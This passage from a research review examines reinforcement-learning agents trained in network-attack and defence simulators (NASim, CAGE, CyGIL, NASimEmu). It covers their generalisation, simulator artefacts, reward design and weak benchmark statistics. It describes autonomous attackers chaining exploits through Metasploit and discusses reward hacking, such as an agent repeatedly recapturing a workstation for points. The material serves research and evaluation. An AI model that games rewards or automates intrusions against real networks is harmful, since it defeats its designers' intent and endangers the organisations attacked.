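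The gyms make an attacker's task easier than it sounds, because the attacker usually keeps its progress after a mistake. For example, an attack might need eight successes in a fixed order, with one correct action among ten at each stage. A random agent would need 80 actions on average if a wrong choice only wasted a step, but more than 100 million if every mistake sent it back to the start. This helps explain why random agents do surprisingly well in some gyms. It also suggests that a defender who evicts the attacker would make learning much harder, as well as making each attack less likely to succeed.

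One remedy is to add intermediate rewards. Ondřej and colleagues gave one agent a bonus of 50 points whenever an action changed what it knew or controlled, and a penalty of 50 when nothing changed. They then divided the total by ten. Such an agent soon stops repeating scans, but it gets the same bonus for a useless discovery as for a crucial one. The researchers also tried a second replay buffer that holds copies of successful steps, so that training would reuse these rare steps more often.

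### Observations that hide most of the network

Because NASim's attacker normally sees only its latest result, Simon, Libin and Mees used the changing networks of StochNASim to test how much different kinds of memory help. They compared ordinary PPO, which has no memory, with four versions that have one:

- Frame stacking adds the last few observations to the current one. Eight worked best.
- Augmented observations add a running record of everything seen so far in the episode.
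- A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network. It carries a compressed memory from step to step and learns what to keep in it.
- Transformer-XL uses attention, which means that it learns how much weight to give each earlier observation it has stored.

The running record needs no learning at all. If Oₜ is the table of results from step t, the record is

Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ),

with the maximum taken entry by entry. Once a scan has turned a machine's entry for a service from 0 to 1, it stays at 1.

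Each method had 250 trials to find good settings, followed by five training runs of 5 million steps. PPO with the running record learned fastest, levelling off after about 1 million steps. Transformer-XL took about 2 million and the others about 4 million. The running record, the simplest form of memory, also earned more reward than two much more elaborate architectures. PPO without memory did better than random choice but needed far more steps to finish an attack.

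By the end of training, the agents with the running record, frame stacking and Transformer-XL all finished in 15 to 20 steps on average. The agent with the running record scanned machines and chose matching exploits, but the Transformer-XL agent didn't scan. It tried one exploit after another until it got in, and then one privilege escalation after another.

Brute force works here because the gym has so few exploits. If a machine runs one of two operating systems and one of two services, one exploit in four will fit. Trying them in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average, which loses 7.5 points at 3 points each, ignoring random failures. Two scans and the right exploit lose 5 points, a tiny difference compared with the 100 points for a target. With 50 services instead of two, there would be 100 exploits, and guessing would lose about 150 points per machine. A policy that guesses does nearly as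 well in this gym as one that scans, but it could be useless on a network with a realistic range of software.

The running record also has a weakness. Its entries can never go back to 0, so if a machine shuts down or an administrator changes a firewall rule, the agent keeps acting on the old information. Simon, Libin and Mees expect hand-built records to become brittle in changing networks, where a learned memory should in principle do better.

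### Neural networks that accept any number of machines

A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs, each with its own weights. Janisch and colleagues built one for NASimEmu with room for 30 hosts and filled the unused positions with zeros. What such a model learns about a host in the third position doesn't apply to an identical host in the twentieth. The later positions also get less training, because small computer networks never fill them.

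Their alternative is a size-invariant network, which applies the same small function φ to the description xᵢ of every machine. It then summarises the whole network with the mean and maximum of the results:

hᵢ = φ(xᵢ), g = [mean(h), max(h)].

The scores for actions against machine i depend on hᵢ and g. The agent uses the same weights for every machine, so it can apply what it learns about one to all the others, and the number of machines can change freely. This version has 4,684 weights, compared with 77,294 for the standard one. The agent also receives the order in which it discovered the machines, which roughly indicates its path through the network.

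Graph neural networks also pass information along the connections between machines, so a machine's score can reflect the machines behind it. Ondřej and colleagues cite work by Nyberg and Johnson in which a graph neural network transferred to new variants of a 13-host CybORG network, while a standard neural network needed retraining.

### What an agent learns from a fixed network

Microsoft points out that an agent can memorise the winning sequence of moves on a fixed network even when part of the network is hidden, because it can replay those moves without using its observations. Researchers have commonly trained and tested agents on the same static network and counted the steps needed to learn the best path through it. Janisch and colleagues criticise this practice as unrealistic.

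Simon, Libin and Mees measured the effect directly by training PPO with the running record on four fixed networks, one of each size from five to eight hosts, and on networks that changed every episode. Each version had five training runs of a million steps. The agents trained on fixed networks levelled off after about 250,000 steps and averaged 195 points on those four networks, but failed badly on 100 new ones. The agents trained on changing networks needed the whole million steps and reached only 167 points. They also scored 167 on new networks, so they were the better attackers despite their lower training score. Part of the fixed-network agents' higher score probably comes from skipping scans, since an agent that has learned which software a machine runs doesn't need to scan it.

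The agents trained on varied networks had still learned some regularities of the network generator. In a separate comparison by size, every method except the LSTM did best on networks with seven hosts. Simon, Libin and Mees attribute this to the rule that fills user subnets with up to five machines, which always puts the seventh host in the same place. An eighth host creates another subnet, and the agents can no longer rely on that fixed placement.

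Changing only the addresses on a network can make a memorised attack fail. Ondřej and colleagues made six versions of one NetSecGame scenario that differed only in host and subnet addresses, then trained agents on five and tested them on the sixth. Ordinary value-learning agents failed to apply what they had learned to the sixth version, including one agent that received the full text of each observation, addresses included.

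An agent that used Q-learning with concepts did much better. Before learning, fixed rules replace each address with a description, such as "a host with port 22 open", and afterwards they turn the chosen action back into one with a real address. This agent won about 66 per cent of its games, compared with 6 per cent for a random agent. It used the oldest algorithm in the comparison, so the improvement must have come from how it represented the network. Some other agents practised briefly on the new addresses before their test and recovered part of their performance, but this is not zero-shot transfer.

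### Tests with different sizes and layouts

The CyberBattleSim transfer test mentioned earlier used chains of 4 and 10 machines and an agent with table-based Q-learning. Microsoft also ran the test from the longer chain to the shorter. The agent could not rely on machine numbers, because these change with the size of the network. According to Microsoft's *Benchmark on baseline agent implementations*, inputs such as the number of discovered machines gave the best results when the network size stayed the same, but they transferred less well. The agent transferred better with a sliding window of the ports and machine properties it had found most recently. The test shows that a very simple learner can repeat a familiar pattern of attack along a longer chain, but not that it could recognise a different pattern.

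The Canadian group behind CyGIL had a similar problem with its agent's inputs. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), Li, El Rami and colleagues first gave their agent a large table with a row for each host. The agent coped with new addresses, which the table left out, but failed when it discovered the hosts in a different order or found more of them. They then removed all details about individual hosts. The new observation recorded only whether the attacker had each kind of information that its actions required, and whether the last action had produced more of it.

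The new agent completed the attack in all ten attempts on each of four altered networks. One had new addresses, one had new host names and a new order of discovery, one had hosts added and removed, and one had important hosts moved to other subnets. But the weaknesses stayed on the same important hosts, and the firewall still allowed the connections between them, so the best sequence of techniques never changed. The agent also no longer chose its targets. Instead, the attack software sent each command from every machine it controlled to every destination for which it had enough information, which would be very noisy in a defended network.

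Janisch and colleagues changed more of the network between training and testing. They trained the standard and size-invariant agents with PPO on two kinds of scenario. Behind the entry subnet, one kind had only a user subnet without sensitive machines, and the other also had a sensitive subnet. The test scenarios had three internal subnets, including a database subnet that the attacker could reach only through the user subnet. In half of them, the attacker started in the user subnet instead of the entry subnet. The researchers trained on small versions and tested on medium ones, then swapped the sizes because small training networks would leave many of the standard agent's 30 places empty. Two of the subnet types had 1–3 and 2–5 machines in the small versions, and 4–6 and 6–10 in the medium ones.

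In each 20-step episode, the agents tried to gain full access to as many sensitive machines as they could. Over six runs, the two architectures did about equally well on the training scenarios, but the size-invariant one did better on the new scenarios in both directions. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the CyberBattleSim test because the route to the target changed as well as the size. However, the result mainly shows which architecture did better. Janisch and colleagues plot the average reward per step, and the scales for training and new scenarios aren't comparable, so the plots don't show how much performance the better agent lost.

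In both sets of scenarios, the agents could also use MySQL, a database program, as a clue to which machines were sensitive. Every sensitive machine ran it, and other machines ran it only at random. An agent that had learned to target MySQL would therefore have had an advantage in the new scenarios. The researchers included this clue deliberately, and real attackers use similar ones, but it was more reliable here than it would be across real organisations.

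### NASimJax and the automatic choice of training networks

If varied practice produces general skill, training has to cover many networks, so the simulator's speed matters again. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues rewrote NASim to run both the simulation and the learning on a graphics card, and reached 1.6 million steps per second, against about 18,000 for the original. At those rates, a billion steps would take about ten minutes instead of almost 16 hours, although simulations of larger networks run more slowly.

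The generator spreads a fixed number of hosts over a fixed number of subnets and gives them random software. A setting called topology density is the probability that one subnet can connect to another. At low densities, the attacker can't reach some subnets, which leaves a smaller and easier problem. With 40 hosts and the highest density tested, 0.15, the attacker could reach about 34 hosts on average.

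The simplest way to train on such networks is domain randomisation, which generates a new one at random after every episode. This wastes practice on networks that are already too easy or still too hard. Prioritised level replay tries to choose more useful ones, in the following steps:

1. The generator makes a batch of new networks, and the agent attacks them.
2. The program estimates the agent's regret on each network, meaning the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. Nobody knows the best possible return, so one common estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that network and compares it with the critic's current prediction.
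3. The program stores the networks with the highest regret in a buffer with room for 10,000.
4. Once the buffer is half full, each further round either tries new networks or replays stored ones. The chance of a replay was between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the agent.
5. For a replay, the program ranks the stored networks by regret and picks each with a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). With β at 2, which most of the agents used, the network in fourth place comes up half as often as the one in first place. The program reserves some picks for networks that the agent hasn't tried recently, because their scores may be out of date.
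6. The agent practises on the chosen networks, and the program updates their scores. A network that the agent has mastered falls in the ranking.

In the original method, the agent also learns from the new networks in step 1. A "robust" version uses them only to calculate scores, and the agent learns only from replays. Both versions need rewards to be comparable across networks. A network with more targets offers a higher total reward and so tends to have larger regret, which would make the program favour large networks even when the agent had nothing to learn from them. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues therefore divided each reward by the maximum available from the targets in that network.

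They trained agents at low, medium and high densities for each network size, with five runs per combination, and tested every agent on 50 networks at each of five densities. With 16 hosts, the training density made little difference, and all methods solved about 90 per cent of the networks. With 26 hosts, agents trained at the lowest density did best overall, even on networks denser than any they had trained on. Domain randomisation with ordinary masking did worst at the highest training density, solving only 29 per cent of networks on average. The researchers suggest that sparse networks act as a natural curriculum, in which the agent masters short attacks before it faces long ones.

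Success rates fell further with 40 hosts, and replay helped more. At the highest training density, three of the four replay agents still performed well, while the agents trained with domain randomisation performed poorly. The fourth replay agent, which combined the original method with two-stage choice, never solved a network. Its practice runs on new networks stopped before it could finish such long attacks, so almost all of them failed. The two-stage design made this worse because a failed attack counted equally against the choice of machine and the choice of action, even if only one was wrong. The robust version avoided the problem by not learning from those unfinished attacks.

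A later version of the study adds agents with recurrent memory and ACCEL, a method that also edits stored networks to make new ones. That version's 437 training runs took about 451 hours in total, so a careful comparison needs a lot of computing even in a very fast simulator.

### What stayed the same in the test networks

| Gym | What changed between training and testing | What stayed the same | What the result supports |
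|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBattleSim | Number of machines, 4 or 10 | The chain structure | Generalisation to other lengths of one pattern |
| StochNASim, agents with four fixed networks | Layout and software | The list of exploits | Success on the training networks only |
| StochNASim, agents with varied networks | Software, and size between five and eight hosts | The generator and the list of exploits | Generalisation to networks of the same kind |
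| NetSecGame | Addresses | Everything else | Success on the training networks for ordinary agents; narrow generalisation for the agent with concepts |
| CyGIL | Addresses, names, extra hosts and subnets | The weaknesses and the route between important hosts | Generalisation of one attack sequence |
| NASimEmu | Size, number of subnets and starting point | The list of exploits and the MySQL clue | Generalisation to new layouts, especially for the size-invariant agent |
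| NASimJax | Connections between subnets and how common they were | Number of hosts and the list of exploits | Generalisation to other densities, much weaker with 40 hosts |

NASimEmu and NASimJax provide the best evidence that an agent can generalise, because the attacker had to find routes it hadn't practised. NASimJax also reports success rates over many networks, but its mask gave the agent some of the information it would otherwise have needed reconnaissance to find. It also trained and tested each agent at a single network size, so an agent that solved 16-host networks was never tested on 40-host ones. StochNASim's result is smaller in scale but easier to interpret, because its agents had to discover each machine's software themselves.

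The fixed list of exploits is a deeper limit because it is built into the agents. A standard policy network has one output for each action on the list and one input for each service it might find, so the agent can't perceive or attack a service that isn't on the list. NASimEmu's size-invariant network accepts any number of machines, but it still describes each one with the same fixed set of entries. These agents can learn to find familiar weaknesses in an unfamiliar arrangement, whereas a human tester in a new organisation regularly comes across software they have never attacked.

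C-CyberBattleSim is one attempt to loosen this limit. It builds varied training scenarios from real data on internet-facing services and from the US National Vulnerability Database. It also trains a separate model to turn their features into lists of numbers called embeddings. If similar vulnerabilities get similar embeddings, an agent might respond sensibly to one it hasn't trained on. A direct test would be to hold back some vulnerabilities during training and then check whether the agent could exploit them.

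## Does a high score show attack skill or knowledge of the simulator?

A high score can come from attack skill or from knowledge of the simulator, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Training makes an agent repeat whatever earned reward, whether it relies on a pattern that holds on real networks or one that exists only because of a programmer's shortcut. Researchers call a feature that exists only in the simulator an artefact. One example is the fixed place of the seventh host in StochNASim.

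Attempts to make a gym more realistic can add artefacts too. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) gave CybORG's defender the ability to patch, isolate and reconnect machines, as human operators can. Each machine has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an exploit fails. Patching raises the score by 0.3, and each attempt by the attacker lowers it by 0.35 to represent what the attacker learns about the machine.

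After one patch, the first exploit has a 70 per cent chance of working. If it fails, the second is certain to work. After three patches, successive attempts have a 10, 45, 80 and 100 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones fail. A real patch closes the flaw however often someone tries to exploit it, but an attacker trained under this rule should learn that repeated attacks succeed against patched machines. Tholl and colleagues trained only defenders, so they didn't test this prediction.

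### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers differences between the virtual network and the real one, including their machines, users and threats. The modelling gap comes from turning network activity into the time steps, observations, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. A perfect copy of a company's network would close the virtualisation gap, but an agent trained on it could still receive observations that nobody could collect in practice.

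The framework is about defenders. The last column below extends it to attackers, which Hicks and colleagues don't do themselves.

| Part of the gap | Typical fault for a defender | Equivalent fault for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation: network and hosts | The agent learns quirks of the simulated machines | Exploits work or fail for reasons that don't apply to real software |
| Virtualisation: users and threats | Simple attackers produce brittle defences, and without users the agent may disrupt normal work | Without a defender, noise costs nothing; without users, there is no normal activity to hide in |
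| Modelling: timing | Actions that take seconds and actions that take minutes each count as one step | The attacker never has to weigh a slow, quiet method against a fast one |
| Modelling: observations | The agent sees directly that a machine is compromised | The agent sees addresses, software or results that real tools would not reliably report |
| Modelling: actions | Broad actions hide decisions that operators have to make | "Exploit" hides the work of fitting an attack to its target |
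| Modelling: rewards | Points don't reflect whether the organisation can keep working | Points reward captured machines that bring the objective no closer |

Participants in the workshop repeatedly complained about "magic" observations, which contain information that no monitoring tool could supply. Several attackers have had similar help. NASim gives its agent the address of every machine, and NASimJax's mask rules out exploits that don't fit a machine's software, even if the agent hasn't scanned it. One of the scripted attackers in CybORG's second public challenge, CAGE 2, has the route to its target from the start, so its success isn't evidence that an attacker could find that route by reconnaissance. According to the guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, this attacker never touches three of the four machines in the final subnet.

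An observation can also contain too little information. In *SoK*, a review of common errors in this field, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) examined Link, an agent that looks for flaws in web applications. Link's designers had used a single input for several different page elements, so the agent couldn't tell some of its own attempts apart. Giving these elements separate inputs raised the number of inputs from 47 to 53 and the average share of flaws found from 75 to 85 per cent, over 20 training runs for each version. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 59–91 and 77–94, overlap a good deal, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

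### Faults in CAGE 2

CAGE 2 is the version of CybORG that appears most often in published work. A defender protects a network of 13 machines in three subnets, and a scripted attacker tries to reach and disrupt an operational server. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found faults in the actions, the rewards and the observations:

- The program mistook one kind of decoy for another, and some exploits failed on machines that they should have worked against.
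- The defender should lose points for every exploited machine, but only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty.
- On some machines, the defender's observations missed intrusions much more often than on others.

According to the project's guide, the action for removing an intruder always reported success, even when it failed. It could not remove an attacker who had come in through a process with the highest level of access. A defender that relied on the reported result could leave the attacker in control of a machine.

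Emerson and colleagues repaired the bugs and think that many of them probably influenced the defenders' strategies. They do not report rerunning the challenge entries on the repaired version, so the effect on the published ranking is unknown. The reward fault would matter just as much to a learning attacker. An attacker that earned whatever the defender lost would learn to prefer the exploits that triggered the penalty over others that did equal damage. The odds of detection are also fixed. The defender always sees password guessing against a remote-login service, but sees most other exploits 95 per cent of the time. An attacker that lost points for being seen would learn to avoid password guessing because of the odds set in the code.

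Hicks and colleagues at Oak Ridge tried to extend CAGE 2 before they built Cyberwheel. They gave up on it for six reasons: the network layout was hard to change, the attackers behaved inadequately, there was no emulator, there were no visualisation tools, the observations scaled poorly to larger networks, and some of the code was dead. The fixed layout and weak attackers let a defender score well by learning one situation. Without an emulator, nobody could check the result against real machines. Dead code and missing visualisation tools don't distort a score themselves, but they make distortions harder to notice.

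In *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024), Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues also object that existing simulators take observations straight from the network's true state, so the agent has to detect intrusions as well as make decisions. In Cyberwheel, each attack action produces an alert that passes through simulated detectors, which can drop the alert, add noise or raise a false alarm. In one of their examples, malware on host A exploits host B, and the defender receives a report about host C. The designer still has to decide how often each detector errs, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Cyberwheel's results depend on those assumptions and on specific scenarios. But a reader can see the assumptions and change them. An attack gym could make scan results unreliable in the same way, though none of the three main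 ones does so by default.

### Rewards that miss the goal

The reward can be wrong even if everything else in the gym works. Suppose an attacker earns 100 points for its target and 20 points each time it captures a workstation, and that a defender wipes the workstation one step after each capture. The attacker could recapture it every second step. With a discount factor of 0.95, doing so indefinitely is worth

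20 ÷ (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 205 points,

or more than twice the value of the target. A well-trained agent would stay at the workstation, and its score would be excellent. This is reward hacking, meaning that a policy collects the reward without achieving what the designer wanted.

There is a standard way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and pays only for changes in it:

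F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If each captured workstation adds 20 to the potential, a capture earns 0.95 × 20 = 19 points. Losing the workstation one step later subtracts 20, which discounting reduces to 19, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out that any other kind of added reward may lead the agent away from the best policy. They consider it an open question whether designers can construct a suitable potential when the agent sees only part of the network.

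CAGE 2's rewards don't follow this rule. According to the Turing Institute's guide, the defender loses 0.1 points per step for an exploited user machine and 1 point for restoring any machine. With nine steps left and no risk that the attacker will spread, a defender scores better by leaving the intruder alone. The defender also loses 10 points for each step that the operational server is disrupted, so the designers have, perhaps without meaning to, made one step of disruption as bad as a hundred steps of an intruder on a user machine.

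Bates and colleagues tested whether simpler rewards would work better. They trained defenders in Yawning Titan and in MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2 that comes with CybORG++. To compare agents that had learned from different rewards, they needed a measure that didn't depend on any of them. They counted compromised machines, including any that the attacker captured and the defender cleaned up within the same step, which the usual reward and observation leave out:

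Score(t) = max(machines compromised during step t, machines compromised at its end).

The best rewards were sparse, meaning they were zero in most situations. One gave the defender a point whenever no machine was compromised, and another also subtracted a point when every machine was compromised. In Yawning Titan, defenders trained with these rewards left 2.7 and 2.0 machines compromised, averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines. Defenders trained with the two detailed rewards, which subtracted a point for every compromised machine, left about 6.2 and 6.3. The difference was much smaller in MiniCAGE, where defenders left 1.29 machines compromised with the first sparse reward and 1.41 with the standard one.

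The new measure can be misleading too. MiniCAGE agents trained with the first sparse reward allowed far fewer intruders to gain high-level access in the important subnets, but let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, against 0.03 with the standard reward. Bates and colleagues call this a slight increase and consider the overall policy better aligned with security. An organisation that depends on that server might reasonably prefer the agent trained with the standard reward. A count of compromised machines isn't enough to choose between the agents because it treats all machines as equal. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting which hosts are attacked, how often and by what means, alongside any total.

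The argument for sparse rewards also doesn't easily apply to attackers. Bates and colleagues explain that sparse rewards work partly because a defender starts each episode with a clean network, which is already the goal. An attacker starts far from its goal and may never reach it by chance. Attackers therefore need intermediate rewards more than defenders do, which creates more opportunities for reward hacking.

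### What went into a CAGE 4 score

The most detailed audit of a score is *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* by Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026). They reproduced the published scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison in the fourth CAGE challenge. A perfect score is zero, and every loss lowers it.

Restoring a machine in CAGE 4 takes five steps, and the simulator discards, without an error message, any order the agent receives during that time. This is deliberate, but the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore order, including discarded ones, and the reward tables in the challenge's documentation don't list this penalty. Both defenders normally check whether an agent is busy before sending it an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, it lost 146 points per episode on top of its usual loss of about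 136, even though the simulator carried out the same actions at every step.

The penalty for restoring machines also accounts for about 40 points of the 51-point gap between the two defenders. Some penalty is reasonable, since a machine is unavailable while someone restores it. But someone who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that H-MARL Expert was much better at stopping attacks, when most of its lead came from sending fewer Restore orders.

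The simulator also discards orders given to an attacker that is still carrying out an earlier one, and an exploit in CAGE 4 takes four steps. The scripted attacker checks whether it is busy and, if so, waits. A learning attacker that chose a new exploit at every step would have three out of four discarded, so a researcher who counted its choices would greatly overestimate how many exploits it ran.

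### Weak statistics and weak comparisons

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. Each had appeared at a leading venue or received more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 problems and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Every paper had at least two of the problems, and the average was 5.8. Only six of the papers concern penetration testing, however, and the review doesn't give separate figures for them.

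| Problem | Clearly present | Partly present | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| No proper analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Hidden information treated as if the agent could see it | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Unclear whether the gain comes from learning | 15 | 18 | 50% |
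| No full case for using reinforcement learning over other methods | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 41% |

CAGE 4 shows why variation matters. Its evaluation script fixes the random events in the environment but not the random choices of the agent. For KEEP, those choices account for about 89 per cent of the variation between episodes. Episode scores have a standard deviation σ of roughly 63 points, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 63 ÷ √100 = 6.3. On the official leaderboard, only 4.65 points separate first place from second. If both entries vary as much as KEEP, the number of episodes each would need before the 95 per cent margin of error shrank to the size of that gap is

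n = 2 × (1.96 × 63 ÷ 4.65)² ≈ 1,400.

A high score may also come from a lucky training run. Testing the same agent over more episodes would measure its score more precisely, but would not show how much scores vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's training program and retrained it with three random seeds. The new agents scored between −317 and −190, and one of the three matched the published agent. Researchers who trained only one agent could have reported any of these scores as the method's performance.

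McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They also recommend reporting confidence intervals and a measure of the worst cases. Bates and colleagues used 25 runs per experiment and tested each final agent over 1,000 episodes. Tholl and colleagues compared 162 combinations of settings for PPO and 486 for DQN, with five short runs of each, and ranked them by the average reward at the end. They acknowledge that training may have stopped too early. Picking the highest of hundreds of noisy averages also tends to favor lucky combinations, so the top score is probably too high.

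Tholl and colleagues also rescaled the reward, which turns a total of −50 in the original CAGE 2 into about +61 over their 32-step episodes. Even the sign of a score can therefore differ between papers because of how researchers scale the reward. Rice and colleagues examined five published tables that compare CAGE 4 agents and found that none gave enough detail to make its numbers comparable.

A comparison with a random agent is easy to run and often informative, as it was on CyberBattleSim's toy network. McFadden and colleagues tested an agent that edits records of malware behaviour until a detector no longer recognises them. Choosing the edits at random worked well too, so much of the agent's apparent skill came from the list of edits its designers had given it.

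An agent's score also depends on how difficult the test is. In another of their experiments, two agents searched for database flaws in web applications. One had practised on applications with and without input filtering, and the other only on applications without it. Both found about 89 per cent of the flaws in unfiltered applications. In filtered applications, the first found 41 per cent and the second 30 per cent. Testing only on unfiltered applications would have made both agents look far more capable than they were and hidden the difference between them.

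### The case for simple simulators

Making simulators more realistic takes a lot of work and doesn't always solve the problem. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) estimates that building an environment may take a year or more, and that the result may still be too unrealistic for agents to transfer to a real network. *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* (2023) argues that cybersecurity is too complex for training without some abstraction, though it accepts that simulations may lose crucial details. Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a "minimum viable problem", a small version that keeps the essential decisions and leaves out whatever would obscure them. They are wary of custom simulators of medium realism, which can be complicated and still fail to match a real network.

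Researchers can sometimes work out the best possible score for a small problem. In one of Bates and colleagues' experiments, the attacker attempts a capture in 90 per cent of steps and never fails, and the defender moves second. The best possible defence therefore leaves an average of 0.9 machines compromised per step. On a 50-machine network, all 25 agents trained with each of the two best sparse rewards reached that figure, and none of those trained with the detailed rewards did. Nobody knows the best possible score for a realistic network, so researchers could have said only that one group did better than the other.

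Simple simulators are also fast enough for proper statistics. MiniCAGE ran about 950 times as fast as the original CAGE 2 when it simulated 100 networks in parallel. Unlike the original, it also has an interface for training attackers. Emerson and colleagues ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders in both versions, for 500 episodes each, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly. A learning agent might still find a difference that the scripted agents didn't trigger, and matching CAGE 2 is no evidence that MiniCAGE matches a real network. Even with fast simulators, Bates and colleagues needed about 1,478 processor-days in total.

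Another advantage of simulators is that tests can be repeated exactly. Once Rice and colleagues had fixed all the random choices, the same test gave the same score on two different computers, down to the last printed digit. They could then change one rule and attribute the whole difference in the score to it. This is much harder with emulated machines, because their timing varies from run to run. The same method could test whether an attack agent depends on an artefact of the simulator. A researcher could change the suspected feature, such as the fresh random draw that NASim makes for every repeated exploit, and see how much of the score remains.

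Hicks and colleagues support simple models only if someone checks them against real software or a high-fidelity environment. Their example of good practice for attack simulators is NASimEmu, whose simulator and emulator share an interface, so researchers can run the same agent in both.

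## Do trained attackers carry over to other simulators and to real machines?

Attackers trained in simulators have worked on real machines in several small tests, but only where people had already prepared a working tool for nearly every action the policy could choose. They have also transferred from one simulator to another, though less reliably. None of the tests described here put a simulator-trained attacker in a defended network of real machines, and some have no reported success rate.

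### From an abstract action to a real command

A policy trained in NASim chooses actions such as "exploit the file-transfer service on the third machine". No computer can carry out that instruction as it stands, so a translation layer has to connect the policy to real tools. The one that Janisch and colleagues built for NASimEmu works as follows:

1. The policy receives a table of the machines it has discovered, and picks an action and a target.
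2. A wrapper, which is a program between the policy and the tools, looks up the action in a list. For an exploit, it finds the matching ready-made module in Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing toolkit, and fills in the target's address and other settings.
3. The toolkit runs the module. If the attacker can't reach the target directly, the toolkit sends the traffic through machines that the agent has already captured.
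4. The wrapper reads the toolkit's log to find out whether the attack worked and what level of access it gave.
5. The wrapper enters the result in the table, and the policy picks its next action.

The policy chooses only the next step and the machine it applies to. People found the vulnerabilities, wrote the exploits, chose their settings and wrote the program that interprets the log. To add another service to NASimEmu, someone has to write scripts that install it, a procedure for detecting it in a scan, and converters for the new action and its result. The toolkit must already contain an exploit for the service. Simulated actions with no real counterpart do nothing. For example, NASimEmu has no real version of the process scan, but the trained agent sometimes chose it anyway.

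CyGIL uses a different tool, MITRE's CALDERA, which security teams use to imitate known attackers. CALDERA formats and launches commands, but a human expert normally has to select each one. In CyGIL, the agent selects the commands, and CALDERA fills in details such as addresses and credentials.

### An emulator that generates its own simulator

The Canadian researchers who built CyGIL blame most transfer failures on the simulators' broad actions. A real red team may have more than ten ways to discover machines on a network, each of which works under different conditions, while a typical simulator has a single "network discovery" action. A policy trained with that single action hasn't learned which method to choose. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, therefore kept the emulator's 16 actions, eight of which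 are ways to move between machines, and generated a simulator from the emulator's logs.

The logs record what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. For each observation o and action a, the program counts how often each next observation o′ followed and turns the counts C into probabilities:

P(o′ | o, a) = C(o, a, o′) ÷ Σ C(o, a, ·).

If an action ran ten times from the same observation and captured a new machine three times, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time in the simulator. Nobody has to program the network's behaviour, and generating the simulator takes a few seconds. But the counts depend only on what the agent saw, so the simulator averages over any network differences the agent couldn't see.

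Training took 7 to 20 days in the emulator. In the generated simulator, it took about 17 minutes with DQN, 26 with PPO and 6 with C51, a later variant of DQN. But the first attempts saved no time overall, because the simulator needed so much data. Ten days of logged random actions weren't enough for an agent to learn the best attack. The log of a complete training run in the emulator was enough, but by then the researchers already had a trained agent. The simulator was useful mainly for later work, such as trying other algorithms and rewards.

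Li and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training. They started an agent in the emulator and stopped after 35.5 hours, when its attacks had become shorter but were still far from the best. They generated a simulator from the log of that run, trained a new agent in it for 29 minutes, and let this agent continue in the emulator for about an hour. Eight more episodes gave them enough data for a better simulator, in which a third agent learned the best attack in four minutes. The process took about 37 hours. They later reduced this to about 15 hours by using algorithms that learn from less data.

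The third agent could learn an attack that no earlier agent had completed, because the simulator can join parts of different attempts. If one recorded attempt got from A to B and another got from B to C, an agent in the simulator can go from A to C. If the log has no record of an action, the simulator usually leaves the attacker's observation unchanged, as if the action had failed. The agent loses points for these failures, so it tends to stay within the part of the network that the log covers.

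Back in the emulator, the third agent carried out the best attack in all 50 test runs. This is good evidence of zero-shot transfer from a simulator to real operating systems and tools. However, the simulator was built from the same nine-host network that the agent then attacked. Another CyGIL agent succeeded on the four altered networks described earlier, but those networks kept the original weaknesses and the route between the important hosts. To use this method on another organisation's network, an attacker would first need to spend many hours on clumsy trial and error there without being noticed.

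A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) generated a simulator from 157,000 logged steps without removing the effects of virtual machines that had crashed or restarted. Some agents got erratic scores in the simulator even though they performed the best attack in the emulator. The researchers concluded that agents should have their final evaluation in the emulator.

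### Simulator-trained attackers on virtual machines

NASimEmu's simulator uses general rules instead of a record of one network, so its transfer test is harder for the agent. Janisch and colleagues set up ten virtual machines, including a router and the attacker's machine, on one ordinary computer. The emulator has six services, five of them exploitable, and one privilege escalation that works on every Linux machine.

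The agent scanned the entry machine, exploited it and discovered four more machines in two subnets. It captured one of them and found no sensitive data, so it moved to the other subnet. There it chose a machine running MySQL, the database program that had marked sensitive machines in training. It broke in, gained full access and retrieved the target file, all within 17 steps. Some connections and exploits failed for no obvious reason, but the agent got past these failures by trying again.

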